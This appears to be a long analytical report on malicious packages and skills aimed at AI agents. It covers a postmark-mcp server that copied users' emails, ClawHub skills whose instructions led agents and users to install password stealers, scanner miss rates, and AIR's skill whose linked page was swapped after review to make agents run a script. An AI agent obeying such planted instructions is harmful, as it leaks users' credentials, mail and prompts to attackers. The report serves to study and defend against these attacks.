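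Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* added an error to the estimate. It described the 300 organisations as 20% of 15,000 users, but Koi's starting figure was 1,500, and 20% of 15,000 would be 3,000. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected customer or said how many messages were copied. Postmark may be able to count them because its own systems delivered every copy, and whoever controls the publisher's mailbox could count them too.

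The method is serious even though the scale of the incident is uncertain. The same line of code would have worked equally well in a popular tool, and each user's losses would have grown with the number of emails their agent sent.

### Discovery and removal

Koi sells a service that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, and it says this service flagged version 1.0.16. Its researchers then read the code and found the new line. Koi claims that no traditional security tool would have caught it. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. As Semgrep notes, the package contained no disguised code and didn't steal passwords or keys. Filling in a "Bcc" field is normal for an email program, so a scanner that looks for the usual signs of malware would have little to report.

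The line is suspicious mainly in context. Neither version 1.0.15 nor Postmark's original had it, and no legitimate email tool needs to copy its users' messages to one fixed address. A reviewer who compared the package with its previous version or with the GitHub project would have had very little new code to read.

Checking the text that a server presents to the model would not have revealed the attack, because the tool names and field labels in version 1.0.18 are harmless. Snyk recommended its own MCP-Scan, which, among other things, looks for hostile instructions in tool descriptions, but acknowledged that this attack was in the code.

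Koi reported the package to npm and asked its publisher, phanpak, for an explanation. Phanpak did not answer and deleted the package. Infosecurity Magazine also wrote to phanpak without success, so the motive remains unknown. On September 26 a public database of malicious packages added the entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which marks postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards. Companies can detect the package if their security software checks installed packages against such entries.

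Deleting a package from npm prevents new downloads but doesn't remove it from computers that already have it. The installed server could keep running without npm or the publisher, because the address for the copies was in its code and the user's key was in the agent's settings. As long as the key worked and the mailbox accepted mail, each new email sent with the tool also went to that address.

Users therefore had to act themselves. Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told them to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys that had appeared in their emails. Snyk also advised replacing the Postmark key. The package had to be uninstalled first, because a user who put a new key into the old settings would have given it to the same program.

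Postmark was in a better position than npm to stop the remaining copies because they all went through its service to one address. Postmark did not mention blocking that address in its statement.

Postmark now publishes its MCP server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp, a name that ties the package to ActiveCampaign's npm account. In a post about the server's first year, Postmark says its logs now identify traffic from the official server, making it easier to distinguish from other programs using the same Postmark account. Postmark's sample settings don't specify a version, and they include an option that automatically accepts npx's installation prompt. Customers who use them will know that the package comes from ActiveCampaign's account, but may still run a new version without choosing to install it.

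## ClawHub: why scanning a large marketplace misses malicious skills

Koi exposed postmark-mcp after noticing one suspicious change in one package. A marketplace operator has a harder job because it must judge every package, and strangers may upload hundreds a day. ClawHub, the public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, has faced this problem since early 2026. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its user's computer, where it can run shell commands, work with files and use the internet.

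OpenClaw became popular very quickly, and almost anyone could publish a skill for it. According to The Hacker News, publishers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. In February 2026, Koi reported that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub had found 341 malicious ones, about 12% of the total. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

### How the ClawHavoc skills worked

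The campaign's skills posed as tools that many people want, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube utilities and connections to Google Workspace. Many were near-copies of each other. Koi's list includes 29 skills named youtube-summarize, each with a different random ending.

Suppose a user installs one of these to summarise videos. The documentation looks professional, but under "Prerequisites" the author claims the skill needs another program first. Windows users get a download link, and Mac users get a command to paste into the terminal. On a Mac, the command downloads Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. If users run the command themselves, the agent's permission settings don't apply.

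VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines a malicious ClawHub skill named "Yahoo Finance". None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus engines flagged the skill. Its package gave them almost nothing to detect because it held only the instruction to fetch a program from another website. When VirusTotal checked the final Mac program separately, 16 engines flagged it as malicious.

The campaign was crude in other ways. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher's account, so limiting how many skills a new account could publish might have stopped much of it. Anyone who read the instructions could have seen the request to run an outside program.

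Koi counted the remaining six skills separately. Three had instructions telling users to install a fake login tool. Two had working search functions that also gave the attacker control of the computer, and one was disguised as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored credentials to a web address.

### Why later counts differ

Other security companies examined the marketplace at about the same time and got very different results. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* put the share of malicious skills at about 17%. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from ClawHub and other marketplaces, or about 2%.

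Duplicates probably explain much of the gap, since Snyk's team removed them and Koi listed every copy. Removing duplicates can shrink a count considerably. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and found only 100 distinct ones. Koi's method is better for estimating how likely users are to come across a malicious skill, since they see all the copies. To estimate how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise, it is better to leave out duplicates.

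The share of skills found to be malicious also depends on the date of the count, because ClawHub grew so fast. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the number had more than doubled while the share had fallen to under 8%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,453 skills that were public on May 31, of which ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 (0.3%) malicious. The data leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed, so it can't be used to work out how many malicious skills people had published by then.

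Researchers also differ in what they count as malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that marketplaces' own checks flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on Skills Directory. Its abstract calls the ClawHub skills malicious, but the figure covers skills that ClawHub reported as suspicious, a much milder label that a skill can get for requesting broad access or explaining poorly what it does. In the data from May 31, 37.8% of ClawHub's skills were labelled suspicious, more than a hundred times the share labelled malicious.

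One such mix-up has already entered the research literature. Wang and colleagues credit Snyk with finding 1,467 "malicious payloads" on ClawHub, but Snyk confirmed 76. The larger number is 36.82% of Snyk's 3,984 skills, and Holzbauer and colleagues give the same percentage for skills with lesser faults, such as an access key written into the code. A careless author can leave a key there without intending harm.

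*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a smaller total in November than Koi had in February. The drop is not evidence that ClawHub became safer, because a narrower definition can also lower the total. A count of skills that deliver malware would leave out one that only tells the agent to leak data.

The highest percentage, 18%, comes from skills submitted to VirusTotal for analysis. In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* reported that 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills were malicious. People have more reason to submit a file they distrust, so this percentage doesn't measure what share of a marketplace is malicious.

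The large surveys agree more closely. The security company ESET found more than 3,000 directly malicious skills among roughly 900,000, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 among 150,108. Both shares are about 0.3%, the same as ClawHub's in May. The true share could be higher, because a survey counts only the malicious skills that its scanner detects.

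### What got past ClawHub's new checks

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded to the first reports by letting signed-in users flag a skill. By default, ClawHub hides any skill that more than three users have flagged. Flagging depends on someone noticing a problem, and a person whose password is stolen may never connect the theft to a skill.

Steinberger then announced a partnership with VirusTotal to scan every published skill automatically. According to The Decoder, ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on those rated suspicious and blocks those rated malicious. It also rescans all active skills daily. The scan includes Code Insight, which uses one of Google's Gemini models to read a skill's instructions and summarise what they would do.

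ClawHub also has its own review, called ClawScan. According to Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, ClawScan combines results from three scanners. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a set of fixed rules detects dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests. An AI model then uses these results and information about the skill's origin to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

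Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on May 17, used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a password-stealing program on Macs. Koi had described this pattern in detail three months earlier, but ClawHub's automated review passed one of the two skills and gave no verdict on the other.

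A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the early campaigns. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The last two carried no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change them after any review. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to profit from a new token. A scanner looking for password theft or known malware would have no reason to flag either one.

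OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so we cannot work out from its report how often ClawHub's checks fail.

Wang and colleagues built a scanner called MalSkills and ran it on 150,108 distinct skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620. Two of the researchers examined each flagged skill separately, a third settled disagreements, and they confirmed that 400 were malicious. About 90% of the confirmed skills stole data.

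Three of the seven marketplaces already had security checks: ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory. The researchers found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on these three, including 230 on ClawHub. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared, so these numbers depend on the researchers' judgement.

### How six scanners performed on known examples

MalSkills first lists the sensitive operations in a skill's code, settings and instructions, such as reading a key or sending data to the internet. It then links operations that handle the same data, even across different files. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to check whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

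To compare it with other scanners, Wang and colleagues assembled MalSkillsBench, a collection of 100 distinct malicious skills from past incidents on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. Guo and colleagues' similarly named MalSkillBench is a separate collection. The table shows each scanner's miss rate and false-positive rate.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
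| MalSkills | 8% | 5% |
| Skill Scanner, from Cisco | 4% | 23% |
| Caterpillar | 18% | 40% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 60% | 50% |
| MASB | 91% | 10% |
| Nova-Proximity | 96% | 25% |

Cisco's scanner missed the fewest malicious skills but flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Skill-Sec-Scan and Nova-Proximity did worse than chance. They flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so a skill they flagged was slightly less likely to be malicious than one they didn't.

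MASB comes from an earlier study that scanned 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Wang and colleagues reran the published version of MASB on the 57 malicious skills they could still obtain, and it detected only six.

The comparison probably favours MalSkills, since its developers also chose the test. The test is also small, so five false alarms among 100 harmless skills are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. All the malicious examples came from known attacks, so the test cannot measure how well any scanner would do against a new kind.

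### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner that does well on such a test can still produce mostly false alarms in a real marketplace, because malicious skills are rare there but made up half of the test set.

Suppose a marketplace has 50,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore catches 475 of the 500 malicious skills and misses 25. It also flags 2,475 of the 49,500 harmless skills. Only 475 of the 2,950 flagged skills, or 16%, are malicious.

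In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on *f*. If the scanner in the example caught all 500 malicious skills, that share would rise only from 16% to 17%. Reducing the false-positive rate would help far more. The table shows the effect for the same 50,000 skills and a scanner that catches 95% of the malicious ones.

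| Malicious share | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 475 | 495 | 49% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 143 | 2,493 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 143 | 75 | 66% |

The last row is close to what happened with MalSkills. About 95% of its alarms were correct on the balanced test, compared with 65% across the seven marketplaces. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of malicious skills.

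But rarity alone would have caused a much bigger drop. If MalSkills had wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in the marketplaces, as it did in the test, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms. It raised 220, a rate of about 0.15%. One possible reason is that the harmless test skills were unusually complex. They came from ClawHub, and Holzbauer and colleagues found that 44% of skills there include a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. Nobody reviewed the roughly 149,500 skills that MalSkills did not flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

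Whether 16% is a good result depends on what the operator does with the alarms. The scanner is very useful if people review every skill it flags. At ten minutes per skill, one person could check all 2,950 alarms in about 12 weeks, but would need about four years to read all 50,000 skills. ClawHub needs some help like this because it grew by more than 500 skills a day between Koi's audit and the end of May.

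If the operator blocks every flagged skill, it shuts out about five honest authors for each malicious skill it stops. If it only shows warnings, users see them mostly on harmless skills and may learn to ignore them, as many Android users did with permission screens. ClawHub blocks few skills and mostly relies on warnings. On May 31, 25,504 skills carried its suspicious label, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about two working years.

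Further evidence suggests that most flags are false. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which a scanner had flagged a skill that belonged to a larger GitHub project. They checked whether the skill fitted the project's documentation and code, and considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A command that looks alarming in a skill on its own may be an ordinary part of the software the skill was written for.

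This method may clear too many skills, since a skill can fit its project and still be harmful. It also works less well for ClawHub, which hosts uploaded skills itself, than for marketplaces that link to GitHub. The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, so we can't compare it with the 0.3% of all skills that the large surveys found malicious.

The 25 malicious skills that the scanner missed would appear to users marked as clean. The 95% catch rate holds only for a fixed set of skills, but a publisher can revise a package until it passes.

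### Why scanners struggle with instructions

Antivirus software was built to recognise harmful programs, but much of the harm in skills comes from ordinary sentences. VirusTotal found that 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills in its October analysis contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions for the agent to follow. In most of the malicious skills, anyone who opened the files could have read the harmful instruction or code, though the author might have made it sound routine.

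A scanner can search for suspicious wording, such as an instruction to download and run a program. But honest authors write the same instruction, because people install a lot of ordinary software this way. Many of MalSkills' false alarms came from such installation steps. Deciding whether a step is dangerous often requires examining the program it downloads, which is not in the package.

To test how well fixed rules work, Wang and colleagues removed the language model from the last step of MalSkills. Without it, MalSkills flagged 49% of harmless skills, up from 5%, and missed 18% of malicious ones, up from 8%. The rules could detect sensitive operations but could not be used to determine why a skill performed them.

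Language models do better because they can take a skill's purpose into account, but results vary by model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, MalSkills missed 5% of malicious skills and flagged 24% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it missed 30% of malicious skills and flagged 14% of harmless ones. Newer models may do better on both measures. Still, in the main test, which used a version of GPT-5.3, the attacks that MalSkills missed included documentation that sent users to outside downloads, which was ClawHavoc's basic method.

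Different kinds of scanner also flag different skills. In Koc and colleagues' data, 35,600 skills were flagged by at least one of ClawHub's three scanners. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

The scanners disagreed most about the 206 skills that ClawHub's review labelled malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. For 50 of them, none of the three scanners had raised a flag, and the reviewing model relied on other information, such as where the skill came from. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should combine several kinds of check, which seems right. But their labels came from an AI model rather than from people, so the data shows how often the scanners disagree, not which of them is correct.

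### Why harmless skills look dangerous

Even a scanner that interpreted every sentence correctly would have trouble identifying malicious skills, because useful skills often need the same access. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that reuses an existing login to copy a user's meeting notes to local files, and a thief would want that login and those notes too. SkillSpector gave the skill a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's review labelled it clean because it did what its description promised.

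ClawHub's review also labelled a skill suspicious when its author probably meant no harm. The skill, published by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer, controlled a Roku television device and worked as expected. The warning was reasonable because the skill could also accept commands through the messaging service Telegram, which the author had not explained properly.

SkillSpector's exfiltration warnings show that a skill's access alone is weak evidence that something is wrong. SkillSpector gave this warning to 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub labelled clean and 3.9% of those it labelled suspicious. Koc and colleagues conclude that the warning is slightly more common among clean skills, but they rely on the raw counts (1,196 clean and 996 suspicious), and ClawHub labelled many more skills clean than suspicious. A warning about dangerous code execution is much stronger evidence, since it applied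 to 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

Scanning misses malicious skills because many legitimate skills also send private data somewhere. One that summarises a user's email has to read the messages and deliver the summary, perhaps to a chat channel the user chose. The same operations are theft if the skill's author chose the channel without telling the user. A scanner can compare a skill's description with its contents, but a vague description may fit both cases.

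One of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October analysis offered help with sales emails. Its instructions directed the agent to blind-copy each personalised message to an outside address, much as postmark-mcp did in code. A sales team might want that instruction if the address belonged to its own archive. The scanner examines the skill before anyone installs it, so it cannot determine which addresses a future user would approve.

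## The AIR experiment: a skill whose instructions changed after review

Some skills tell the agent to read a web page while it works, and whoever runs the page can rewrite it after a scanner has approved the skill. In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported that it had reached about 26,000 agents this way, using a skill that had passed every scanner the firm tried.

### How the skill worked

Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR described the experiment in their report *The Story of Skills*, published on June 22. Hoppe (2026) retraced it in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, using that report and the records on GitHub. AIR's researchers said the preparation took less than an hour.

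Their skill, brand-landingpage, instructed an agent to interview users about their brand and then build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe found the instructions competent and free of malicious code. Before the interview, the agent had to install Stitch's software development kit, a package of code for working with the tool. The instructions directed the agent to an outside documentation page for the details, and told it to treat that page as authoritative and handle the installation without troubling the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new product. The only thing wrong was the page's address, which contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR.

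The Hacker News gives the order of events:

1. AIR pointed the address at Google's genuine documentation, and the scanners passed the skill.
2. It offered the skill to a GitHub repository that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The repository accepted, or merged, the contribution after a few days.
3. It ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script.
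5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted the agents it had reached from these messages.

Suppose a designer used the skill to make the same request before and after the change. The agent would read Google's documentation the first time, but the second time it would read AIR's page and run the script, even though the skill's files had not changed. A criminal's script could have read or sent anything the agent could access.

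AIR's test may have searched people's credential files for email addresses, which is more intrusive than requesting an address. OSV's *MAL-2026-6456* (2026), added to a public database on June 25, describes an npm package that sent data to the same domain as the skill's documentation link. During installation, the package searched several files that often hold login details for anything that looked like an email address and sent only those matches to the domain. The entry doesn't name AIR, so the package may not be the script from the experiment.

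### The gap between review and use

Programmers call this fault "time of check to time of use". A file is checked at one moment, and a program relies on the result later. Anyone who can change the file's contents in between can get around the check without having to disguise the changes.

AIR's version is especially hard to notice because the skill's files stayed the same. Daily rescans, like ClawHub's, would have found the same harmless files each time. Pinning the skill to one version would have kept the link from changing, but not the page it pointed to. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason.

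The scanners had one useful clue, the link's address. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit of an earlier copy from April 23, noted the link but mistook AIR's domain for the vendor's and called the installation a standard procedure. A better scanner could have exposed the skill by comparing the address with Google's real one.

But checking who owns an address works only until the owner changes. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR later found 925 skills that relied on dead links and registered the addresses itself. The skills' authors may well have linked to the right place originally. Sequoia says this gave AIR control of roughly 134,000 agents, but it is an investor in AIR and repeats the company's own figure.

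### What the trust signals measured

The skill's page on the marketplace skills.sh, *brand-landingpage* (2026), displays 37,600 GitHub stars. GitHub users star a whole repository, and this repository had about 36,000 stars before AIR's skill was added. Almost all of the stars therefore came from people who had never seen the skill, but a visitor could easily mistake them for endorsements of it.

A merged contribution shows that someone with control of the repository accepted a set of files. The page behind the link was not one of those files, and anyone who opened the link at the time would have found Google's documentation. To a user, the merge looks like a respected project vouching for the skill, and continuing to do so. Yet Hoppe found the skill still in the repository on September 23, three months after AIR published its report. Whoever controlled the domain by then could still change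 the instructions that agents read on the page.

Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed the merged copy on May 2, rating it safe. That rating covers only the files as they were on that date, but a user who reads it in June will probably assume that it describes the skill's current behavior.

A very similar skill on ClawHub did draw a warning. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) labelled it suspicious on April 19, partly because it could install software from a source that its listing didn't specify. Its overview page lists seven concerns from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, none rated above medium, and a clean result from all 64 antivirus engines that checked it at VirusTotal. Nobody has established whether AIR published the skill. Still, the warning shows that a scanner can flag an unspecified installation source without knowing what the page will contain later. The warning may not have deterred many users,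 because ClawHub put the same label on more than a third of its skills.

People also look at install counts, which can be false. Orca Security investigated a prominent skill marketplace, which it does not name, and found that anyone could raise a skill's count by sending simple web requests. The marketplace counted these requests whether or not anyone had installed the skill.

### How strong the evidence is

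The figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR alone, and AIR has a reason to want a large one. The Hacker News notes that the company is launching a managed skill marketplace and promotes it at the end of the same report. No outside source has confirmed AIR's claims that it reached corporate accounts and could have taken full control of every agent.

The skills.sh page shows 27,500 installs, but this doesn't confirm the figure of 26,000 agents, because an install doesn't show that the agent later used the skill and ran the script. If all 26,000 agents had come through skills.sh, about 19 of every 20 installs would have to be a separate agent that used the skill after AIR changed the page. That share is implausibly high, although some people may have taken the skill directly from GitHub without adding to the install count. The figure could also include duplicates. The npm package sent every address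 it found separately, so if AIR used it, one computer could have produced several messages.

There is better evidence for the method than for the number. Orca's researchers published a harmless skill, waited for the marketplace to scan it and then added malicious instructions. They also raised the install count to several thousand. Real users installed the changed skill while its page still displayed the clean result, and the skill reported the network address and name of each computer on which it ran. The marketplace scanned skills only when they first appeared and when they passed a certain level of popularity. Orca sells security products too, but it showed independently that a skill can keep a clean scan result after its content changes.

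Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), often cited alongside AIR's report, demonstrates a different weakness. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, and concluded that an attacker can keep revising a package until it passes a scanner that doesn't change. The malicious content in those tests was inside the package, so better scanners could catch more such skills, but no scanner could have read AIR's second page before AIR put it online.

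### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Criminals were using the same gap within weeks. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name on July 2, 2026. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5, when their files still matched the originals.

On July 11, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program. The program checked up to 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent the attacker what it found. Each skill's main file still described a legitimate task, so a reviewer who read only that file would have missed the dangerous command. Agents opened the guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip.

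The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks, until Zenity reported them. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, then removed them within 12 hours.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the total at 1.7 million downloads in its headline on August 7. That number adds up the install counts that skills.sh displayed for all the skills in the family. One person who installs six of them adds six to the total, and can add six more by reinstalling them. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people were affected.

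The counters suggest a much smaller number. On July 11, the leading skill had 7,800 recorded installs and all six had 46,600 in total, so their counts must have been nearly equal. The simplest explanation is that most people installed the whole set at once. By August, individual skills had counters near 300,000. If people were still installing the skills together, 1.7 million would mean fewer than 300,000 installations of the set, including repeats. A script that inflated all the counters equally would produce the same pattern, and the true number could then be far lower.

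Even a genuine installation did not always lead to theft. Some people installed the skills before July 11, and others may never have given their agent a reason to open the setup guide. After the takedown, users still had to delete their installed copies themselves, according to TechRadar.

### What the remedies would cost

A marketplace could forbid skills to fetch instructions from outside, which would have blocked AIR's attack but would also affect many other skills. Firmis Labs, a small security vendor, scanned 40,059 skills and found that 2,104 (about 5%) bring untrusted outside content to the agent.

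Many skills that send agents to outside pages probably have a good reason to do so. In March 2026, Snyk's *claude-api* (2026) gave a medium-risk warning to a skill that directs agents to live documentation, including pages on Anthropic's own site. The warning is correct, since those pages can influence what the agent does. But programming interfaces change often, and an agent that relies on old instructions may write code that no longer works.

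A ban would also be hard to define. An agent usually reads an installation guide to follow it, so a marketplace can't ban the instructions without also banning the information. A milder rule could let the agent read any page but require the user's approval before installing anything. But in AIR's case, a user who had asked for a Stitch page would have expected to install Stitch software, and might well have approved it.

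Another remedy is for the reviewer to save a copy of everything the skill refers to, including the documentation page, and for the agent to read the saved copy. AIR's link led to genuine documentation during the review, so the agents would have kept reading that version. Making the copy would also reveal dead links like those in AIR's later study.

It is difficult to copy everything a skill relies on, though. If the saved page tells the agent to install the newest version of a package, the agent still downloads something that nobody has reviewed. The reviewer therefore has to store the package and its dependencies too. Someone also has to keep the copies up to date, because an old guide may recommend a version with a known security flaw.

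This work is easier for an employer than for a public marketplace, because an employer can limit how many skills it offers. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations curate their own collections and pin versions. At the financial company Nubank, a security team reviews skills before developers receive them, according to AI Engineer (2026). AIR's managed marketplace is a commercial version of the same idea, so AIR's interest in selling it doesn't make the advice wrong.

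The remaining option is to review a skill again whenever something changes. This is fairly simple for the skill's own files. The marketplace compares each new version with the one it reviewed, and keeps offering the old version until someone approves the new one. This would delay honest authors' corrections, including urgent security fixes.

Outside pages are much harder to review this way because they change constantly, often only in a date or a menu. If each of the 2,104 skills in Firmis Labs' count relied on one page, each page changed once a week, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy about nine people full time. A scanner could work faster but would make the same kinds of mistakes as on ClawHub. A page's owner can also show a harmless version to the reviewer's computer and a different one to everyone else.

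The table shows how each remedy would have affected the three cases.

| Case | What changed after the check | No fetched instructions | Fixed copy | Review at every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's skill | An outside page | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack | Helps only if reviewers also watch the page |
| Orca's skill | The skill's own instructions | No effect | Keeps the harmless version until someone updates it | Puts the new instructions in front of a reviewer |
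| Zenity's cloned skills | A setup guide inside the skills | Blocks the download only if the ban covers programs | Keeps the harmless version until someone updates it | Puts the new guide in front of a reviewer |

A fixed copy does best across the three cases, provided someone reviews each update. If a skill needs live documentation, a reviewer could check who owns the address and let the agent read the page without installing anything from it. This would have stopped AIR, whose address was wrong from the start. It offers less protection when an attacker takes over the genuine publisher's site or account, because the address is then correct.

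## The MemTensor compromise: malicious updates from a genuine publisher

In September 2026, someone added a credential-stealing program to two packages from MemTensor, which develops MemOS, an open-source memory system for AI agents. One was a plugin on npm that connects OpenClaw to MemOS. The other was MemoryOS, the system's Python package on PyPI. Unlike postmark-mcp, both packages were genuine. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that both had a long history of ordinary releases.

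The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) gives the affected versions:

| Package | Malicious versions | Last version before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| @memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin (npm) | 0.1.21, 0.1.23, 0.1.25 | 0.1.20 |
| MemoryOS (PyPI) | 2.0.34 | 2.0.33 |

Versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 of the plugin were clean. In *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, 林 (2026) suggests that the attacker was alternating versions to test the program. But the same pattern would appear if MemTensor's developers had been publishing ordinary updates at the same time.

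According to 林, the malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on September 23. Antipov credits the security company Aikido with discovering them. Three other companies that watch the registries, SafeDep, Socket and StepSecurity, also published analyses. Socket's analysis, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), went online at 09:16 that morning, so the public had a warning within about seven hours of the first malicious version.

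When The Hacker News reported on the attack that day, PyPI had already blocked new installations of MemoryOS by quarantining it, but the malicious plugin versions were still on npm. According to Antipov, they were gone by September 28, so people could install them for at least several hours and at most about five days.

### How ordinary use set off the theft

When a developer with version 0.1.25 of the plugin starts OpenClaw, the plugin launches a hidden program called sckit and passes it the settings of the agent's process, which often include keys. sckit also searches the developer's home folder for login keys and for tokens that give access to npm, PyPI, GitHub, cloud accounts and other services. It sends what it finds to the attacker's server.

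The developer then asks the agent to write to Dana about the March invoice. Before the model reads the request, the plugin looks up relevant memories, as it should. The malicious version also launches sckit again and passes it the text of the request. 林 writes that this leaked users' prompts, while The Hacker News reports only that sckit received them. None of this involves the model or its tools, so the agent has no tool call to ask the developer to approve.

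A memory plugin is a good target because it runs in a process that, in StepSecurity's words, "routinely handles user input and may inherit valuable credentials". In MemoryOS, the theft began when a program loaded the Python library.

Neither package did anything harmful during installation, when many earlier attacks struck. In August 2025, for example, malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, ran a credential-stealing script straight after installation, according to Datadog Security Labs. Cautious npm users therefore turn off installation scripts. Antipov points out that this would not have stopped sckit, and that a scanner checking only those scripts could have missed it.

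### How the attacker got the publishing tokens

MemTensor released its packages through GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs the build and release steps listed in a workflow file in the project's repository. GitHub stores the publishing tokens separately and supplies them when the workflow runs.

SafeDep concluded that the attacker pushed commits (recorded code changes) that made the workflow leak the tokens. For the npm token, the attacker repeatedly created and deleted branches, which are parallel copies of the code. For the PyPI token, the attacker used commits outside the main branch. A colleague who checked only the main branch would have missed both sets of changes.

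林 reports that the commits came through a maintainer's GitHub account. That doesn't explain how the attacker got in, which Antipov describes as unconfirmed.

Attackers had used GitHub workflows to steal publishing tokens at least a year earlier. In the Nx case, attackers stole the project's npm token through a flaw in its workflow. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) dealt with a separate campaign that altered workflows to steal tokens. PyPI found no compromised accounts on its service, cancelled the affected tokens and advised the maintainers to publish without stored tokens.

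The program also contained commands to publish infected versions of other packages using any tokens it stole. Antipov found no confirmed spread beyond MemTensor's two packages.

### Verified names and the MCP Registry

On npm, only accounts with access to the MemTensor scope can publish packages whose names start with @memtensor, which keeps impostors out of the scope. But npm gives scopes to whoever claims them first, so users still have to learn the right one from the company itself. ClawHub has had the same problem. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls it scope squatting, which means claiming a prefix that users would expect to belong to someone else.

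The official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers launched in September 2025, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or an internet domain. It checks the connection in three ways:

1. To publish a server under `io.github.alice/`, the publisher must prove control of the GitHub account alice.
2. To publish under `com.example/`, the publisher must put a public key in example.com's domain records or on its website, then sign in with the matching private key.
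3. If the server is an npm or PyPI package, the package must contain the server's registered name. This prevents Alice from listing someone else's package as hers.

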